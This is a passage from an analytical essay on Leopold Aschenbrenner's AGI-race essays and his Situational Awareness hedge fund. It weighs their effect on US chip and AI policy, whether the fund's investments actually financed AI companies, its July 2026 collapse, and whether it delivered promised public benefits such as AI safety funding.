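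Futerman draws the opposite conclusion from the same danger. Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence could disable an enemy's nuclear weapons. If so, a nuclear power that saw a rival about to build it would have good reason to attack, and both sides would gain from agreeing not to build it. In the game, the threat of attack lowers the reward for racing alone from 5 to below 4, so holding back together becomes possible again. Each side would have to detect a secret project in time. Mowshowitz had no complete plan for doing so, but thought it "completely and utterly crazy not to try very hard".

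### What Washington did

Officials passed the essays around, and Goldman reports that Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, praised them on social media. But this does not show that anyone changed a policy because of them. A better test is to compare what Aschenbrenner wanted or expected with what the government did. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* provides the record up to May 2026.

| Aschenbrenner's proposal or forecast | What happened |
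|---|---|
| A government-led project that merges the leading laboratories by 2027 or 2028 | The laboratories stayed separate and competed with one another. An order of November 2025, the Genesis Mission, used Manhattan Project language but directed national laboratories to use AI for science. |
| Strict controls on chip exports | The government scrapped a rule limiting chip exports worldwide in May 2025. In December, Trump said Nvidia could sell H200-class chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue. |
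| Data centres in America, not in Gulf monarchies | In November 2025 the government authorised the sale of 70,000 advanced Nvidia chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. |
| A coalition of democracies to develop AGI | Washington made separate deals with individual countries. |
| Closer ties between AI companies and the military | Defence work expanded and included a $200 million contract with Anthropic. |

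This record is evidence against the idea that the essays set American policy, because a government that had accepted Aschenbrenner's view of China would be unlikely to sell China powerful AI chips. His forecast of a government project could still come true, since it extends to 2028.

The record fits Aaronson's narrower worry better. The administration adopted the language of a national race and cut regulation, but it did not adopt the state control and strict export limits that Aschenbrenner thought would make the race survivable. This may not show his influence, since officials who had never heard of him might have done the same. Rivalry with China was already shaping policy when he published. He praised the existing chip controls in the essays, and Mowshowitz noted in his commentary on the interview that the two parties agreed on beating China. The release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025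 gave Washington a much more vivid reason to worry than any essay could. Aschenbrenner may have persuaded some officials that AGI was close and would be decisive in war, but his overall effect on the rivalry was probably modest.

The critics wrote too early to have evidence of a Chinese reaction to the essays. China has become more ambitious since then. Mallaby describes a major speech in which Xi set out a plan to make China the world's leading supplier of AI, and compares the plan to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. China would be competing for customers and influence, which need not involve the reckless sprint to superintelligence that Aschenbrenner feared. The success of American AI companies would be enough to explain China's greater ambition.

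Events have also weakened one of Futerman's arguments. He suggested that AGI might cost so much that only an alarmed government would pay for it, in which case Aschenbrenner's warnings would bring AGI closer. Private companies have financed the buildout without trillions from Congress. The Stargate project alone, which involves OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, planned to invest $500 billion over four years.

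### What the fund adds

The essays would have had most of these effects without the fund, and even its early critic thought the ideas mattered more. But the fund does change Aschenbrenner's moral position, because if the essays made a dangerous race more likely, he has profited from the harm. An academic who made the same mistake would have gained little beyond attention.

The fund may also have given Aschenbrenner a larger audience. Sholto Douglas described it to Goldman as a "theory of change", a way for Aschenbrenner to earn a credible voice in finance. It seems to have worked for a while. When DeepSeek R1 caused technology shares to fall, a large technology fund reportedly kept its shares after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine." That is influence over investors, but it is much harder to tell whether his profits also made officials listen to him more. If they did, the losses of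 July 2026 will have somewhat reduced his authority with them.

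## Whether investing in AI speeds it up, and what the money is for

Aschenbrenner's fund could speed up AI by giving AI companies money they would not otherwise have had, even if his essays never changed anyone's mind. The size of this effect depends mainly on whether the fund buys shares from the companies themselves or from other investors.

### Existing shares and new ones

A company raises money when it sells new shares, and it can spend that money on chips, buildings or researchers. But most trading on a stock exchange is in existing shares, and the buyer's money goes to their previous owner. Most of a hedge fund's purchases there therefore send no money to the companies listed in its filings.

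Such purchases can still help a company indirectly. Demand pushes up the share price, and a higher price means the company gets more for any new shares it sells. Suppose a company is about to sell $500 million of new shares when a fund's buying raises the price by 1%. The same number of shares now brings in $5 million more:

$500 million × 1.01 = $505 million

If the fund instead buys all the new shares itself, it supplies the full $500 million, a hundred times as much.

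That larger figure overstates the fund's effect if other investors would have bought the shares. If they would have taken 90% of them at the same price, the fund added only $50 million to what the company would have raised without it. A popular company might have raised nearly all of the money anyway, but a start-up with few willing backers might have raised little of it.

### Where the fund's money went

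Before the July collapse, the fund's biggest positions were in large listed companies. At the end of June it held $5.7 billion of SanDisk and $5.6 billion of Micron, together more than half of its US stock portfolio, according to The Next Web's *Situational Awareness ran two auctions at once*. Buying those shares on an exchange, or buying options on them, gives neither company any money because the buyer pays whoever sells the shares or options.

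Because of its reputation, the fund moved share prices more than its purchases alone would suggest. Pucker reports that Nebius, a Dutch company that rents out AI computing power, gained several billion dollars in market value after investors learned of the fund's stake. The market data site Barchart reports that shares in T1 Energy also surged after the fund disclosed a holding, and that traders closely follow the fund's filings.

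But Nebius could turn that rise into cash only by selling shares while it lasted. Around the time of the fund's collapse, it instead raised $775 million by borrowing against its AI chips. A high market value may have reassured its lenders, so the fund could still have helped a little. In late July, the fund pushed prices down instead. Rival traders bet that it would be forced to sell, and shares in Nebius, Bloom Energy, SanDisk and Core Scientific fell by between 9% and 24% in four days. Any of these companies would have raised less by selling new shares that week.

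Pucker also reports that the fund took part in SK Hynix's recent stock market listing. This would have supplied capital to the company only if the fund bought new shares rather than existing ones, and Pucker does not say which it bought.

The private deals are better evidence. Startup Intros, a site that tracks start-up funding, lists Aschenbrenner and the trading firm Jane Street as lead investors in a $500 million round in February 2026 for MatX, an AI chip start-up. A lead investor usually negotiates the terms and takes a large part of the round, which encourages others to join. The other investors included the Collisons, Friedman, Gross and Patel.

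The fund also bought at least part of its Anthropic stake directly from the company. Anthropic (2026) named Situational Awareness as one of 18 "significant investors" when it announced a $65 billion funding round in May 2026. It said it would spend the money on safety research, computing power and products. Anthropic's announcement of a $30 billion round that February did not name the fund. The fund first bought Anthropic shares in 2025, but reports of that purchase do not identify the seller.

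Most of the profit must come from the 2025 shares. The 14.8-fold gain reported in November cannot apply to shares bought in the May round, which valued Anthropic at $965 billion, because the company would then be worth about $14 trillion. Only the May purchase certainly gave Anthropic money, but it may have made little difference. A $1 billion investment, for example, would have been about 1.5% of the round, and some of the more than two dozen other named investors would probably have taken the fund's place.

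In July the fund tried to sell Anthropic shares to existing shareholders at a 20% discount, The Next Web reports. The buyers would have paid the fund, with no money coming from Anthropic. A forced sale at a discount can lower the price a company gets for its next shares, but it doesn't take back money already invested, so MatX and Anthropic kept what the fund had paid them.

Among the fund's known investments, the best support for the charge that its money speeds up AI is the $500 million it put into one private company. *Aschenbrenner makes quick return after near-collapse of Situational Awareness* (Investing.com, 2026) reports that the fund invested $400 million in the company after the collapse, having already invested $100 million. The journalist Anthony Ha identifies the company as Source Foundry, a start-up founded by Stanford researchers who want to make chip manufacturing faster and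 cheaper. Few start-ups could easily replace an investor of that size, and if the technology works, it could relieve a shortage that holds back the whole industry.

Aschenbrenner might be proud to supply capital for AI, because he wants the United States to build it first and better American chip factories would help. Supplying capital is a fault only if faster AI is harmful, and he and many of his critics disagree about that. But he also argued for an American lead large enough to allow a six-month pause. Technology that makes chips cheaper for everyone brings superintelligence closer without necessarily widening that lead.

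### Other people's money

People in the effective altruism movement argued about this when the fund launched in 2024. One of them was far more pessimistic than Aschenbrenner about human extinction but still thought investing in AI was sensible. He argued that a single investor hardly affects the market, and that being richer at such a crucial time could be very useful.

Another participant accepted this for safety researchers who put their own savings into Nvidia, but not for Aschenbrenner. He was investing much more money, it belonged to his clients, and they would get most of the profits. The critic thought that if Aschenbrenner planned to get rich now and do good later, he should say so and explain how, but suspected that he simply wanted AI to advance faster.

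Clients matter because their money lets a manager invest more for the same personal gain. Suppose he keeps 20% of the profits on their money. If he doubles $100 of it, he earns $20 and they earn $80. A private investor could make the same $20 by doubling $20 of his own, a fifth of what the manager invested. Borrowing, on which the fund relied heavily, increases the amount invested further.

This comparison is too harsh if the clients would have bought AI shares anyway. A spokesperson told Goldman that they include West Coast founders, family offices, institutions and endowments. Some of them surely had other ways to bet on AI. Still, the critic was right that much of the money at stake belonged to others. Jane Street lost about $15 billion in July, much of it through its investment in the fund.

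The former effective altruism strategist who complained to Goldman about the "race to AGI" made a similar point about scale. Many effective altruists admire people who earn a lot to give it away, so they could excuse some profit from AI. But the strategist said that "at the level of Leopold's fund, you're meaningfully providing capital", and that this carries more moral weight.

The remark was probably an exaggeration when Goldman published it in October 2025, because the fund then managed about $1.5 billion and had placed most of its bets in listed shares. It became more accurate in 2026 with the investments in MatX, Anthropic and Source Foundry. The fund matters a great deal to a few young companies but very little to the buildout as a whole, since the $500 million for Source Foundry is a thousandth of the $500 billion that Aschenbrenner had forecast for worldwide AI investment that year.

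Aschenbrenner may have brought more money into AI by persuading people than by buying shares. A follow-up article in Fortune (2025) describes belief in AGI as "a form of capital", which turns into spending on chips and data centres. His essays and the fund's early returns encouraged that belief. But the investors he impressed could also see AI companies' revenue growing, so it is hard to know how many would have invested without him.

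### A think tank inside a hedge fund

In the 2024 interview, Patel asked Aschenbrenner why he would start an investment firm if AGI was only a few years away. He answered that the decade after AI begins to improve itself would be "maybe the most wild period" and that "capital will really matter" then. He also wanted independence, because he said most people who understood what was coming worked at AI companies or in other positions where they could not speak freely.

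Aschenbrenner said the firm would be "kind of like a brain trust on AI". He said the understanding that made its investments profitable would also let him be a "voice of reason publicly" and advise important people. When Patel mentioned a description of Peter Thiel's hedge fund as a think tank inside a hedge fund, Aschenbrenner replied, "That's what I'm going to try to build," although he had just observed that Thiel's fund "blew up".

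He also gave a more personal reason, which was a friend's joke that the firm was a perfect hedge for him. If AGI arrived, his intelligence would lose its market value but his investments would make him rich, and otherwise he would still be young and clever. That is fine as financial planning, but it is not a public benefit. In his remarks on the fund, he did not say he would give any of the money away.

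Sholto Douglas made a larger claim when he described the fund as a "theory of change", a phrase charities use for an account of how their work leads to the result they want. Here, profits would earn Aschenbrenner respect in finance, that respect would get him a hearing, and people with power would then make better decisions about AI. The early critic from effective altruism added another possible benefit, which is that Aschenbrenner could become a new donor to AI safety research, a field that depends on a small number of donors.

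The table sets out what would show that the fund had delivered each benefit.

| Possible benefit | What would count as delivery | Evidence up to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Informing the public | Research that anyone can read | Interviews, and the leaked November letter to clients. Research published by the fund for the public: none found. |
| Advising powerful people | A decision that followed his advice | Private talks with policymakers and technology executives. A decision traced to them: none found. |
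| A credible voice in finance | Investors or companies taking more care over AI because of him | Investors copied his trades. Safety measures adopted at his urging: none found. |
| Funding AI safety | Donations, a foundation or a public pledge | None found. |

The lack of public research is more significant than the other gaps, because public research fails in its purpose if nobody can find it. The other gaps are easier to explain, since officials and their advisers often keep conversations private and donors can give anonymously.

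*A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI* (Lutz, 2026) reports that in late November Aschenbrenner warned that AI could bring the kind of upheaval feared by Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century critic of the French Revolution. The leaked letter covers much more than the fund's results, so readers who never invested can learn from it.

The fund's staff had little time for public work. For most of its rise, the investment team was two analysts, an economist, a research director and a risk manager, according to The Next Web. Dina reports that 20 people joined in 2026, including a chief compliance officer. A larger staff could produce public research, but investment and compliance work is enough to explain the hiring.

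Unlike a think tank, a hedge fund also has a financial reason to keep its best ideas secret. If it finds that the market has underestimated demand for memory chips, publishing the finding before buying shares in the chipmakers would raise the price it pays. Once it owns the shares, it profits from publicity. The public would therefore tend to learn of a finding after the fund had traded on it, and the fund might never publish one that threatened its holdings. Aschenbrenner could reduce the problem by publishing safety and policy work on a fixed schedule, whatever the fund was trading.

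Aschenbrenner is also less independent of the AI companies than he suggested to Patel. Until Anthropic listed its shares in November, it had to approve any transfer of its private stock. During the July crisis the fund needed that approval overnight, and Anthropic gave it. An investor who may need a company's permission to raise cash is in a weak position to criticise it, though there is no sign that Anthropic used this power to influence what Aschenbrenner said.

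The stake also doesn't give him much control. The roughly $5 billion of shares he held after the crash amounted to about half a percent of Anthropic at its May valuation. He could argue for the strict security he once demanded from OpenAI, and executives might listen, but he could not outvote the other shareholders.

Some critics do not share Aschenbrenner's aims and would not want him to succeed as an adviser. In *jeffreycaruso's Shortform* (2024), a thread on the rationalist forum LessWrong, the user jeffreycaruso asked what had happened to Aschenbrenner's concerns about safety. Another user, mesaoptimizer, replied that Aschenbrenner saw controlling AI as a technical problem only slightly harder than building it, if harder at all. On this reading, he would use the fund's money and influence to push for a military-style AGI project. Douglas's "theory of change" would then work as planned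 and produce the outcome these critics fear.

### Whether the wealth will be there when it matters

Aschenbrenner argues that capital will matter in the years after AI starts to improve itself. That is a reason to be rich in the 2030s, when he expects governments and companies to be fighting over a transformed economy, but not a good reason to delay giving to AI safety. Research on how to control superintelligence is most useful before anyone builds it. He now expects that to happen in 2028, so by his forecast donors have about two years left to fund the research.

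Aschenbrenner had worked at the FTX Future Fund, which gave Patel a grant of about $20,000. Patel told Aschenbrenner that the grant supported him for six months as he built up his podcast. Aschenbrenner replied, "It goes to show how far small grants can go."

The case for waiting to donate is that an AI fund should do best when AI advances quickly, which is also when safety work is most urgent. If progress stalls, the fund does badly, but the money is less needed. A donor who doesn't know how fast AI will advance could reasonably choose an investment that pays out in the more dangerous scenario.

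Borrowing can break that connection, as it did in July. The Next Web reports that the market turned when cheaper Chinese AI models with freely available code unsettled investors. AI was advancing and China was competing harder, which is when, according to Aschenbrenner's theory, capital should be most valuable. Without debt, his fund could have waited for prices to recover, but it had to sell.

The risk grows with the length of the wait. If a fund has a 20% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of surviving four years is only about 41%:

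0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

The 20% is invented, and the real fund survived. Aschenbrenner has since admitted to "an arrogant West Coast attitude" towards experienced investors (quoted in Varun, 2026, *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*). He promised clients that the fund would accept volatility but never risk its existence, though he also told them he might borrow again at lower levels.

If he had given money to safety research in June, his lenders could not have claimed it in July. But each $100 invested in the fund at the start of 2026 was worth $188.50 by the end of September, even after the crash. Waiting was profitable over those nine months, though AI safety benefits only if he gives some of the money away while the research can still make a difference.
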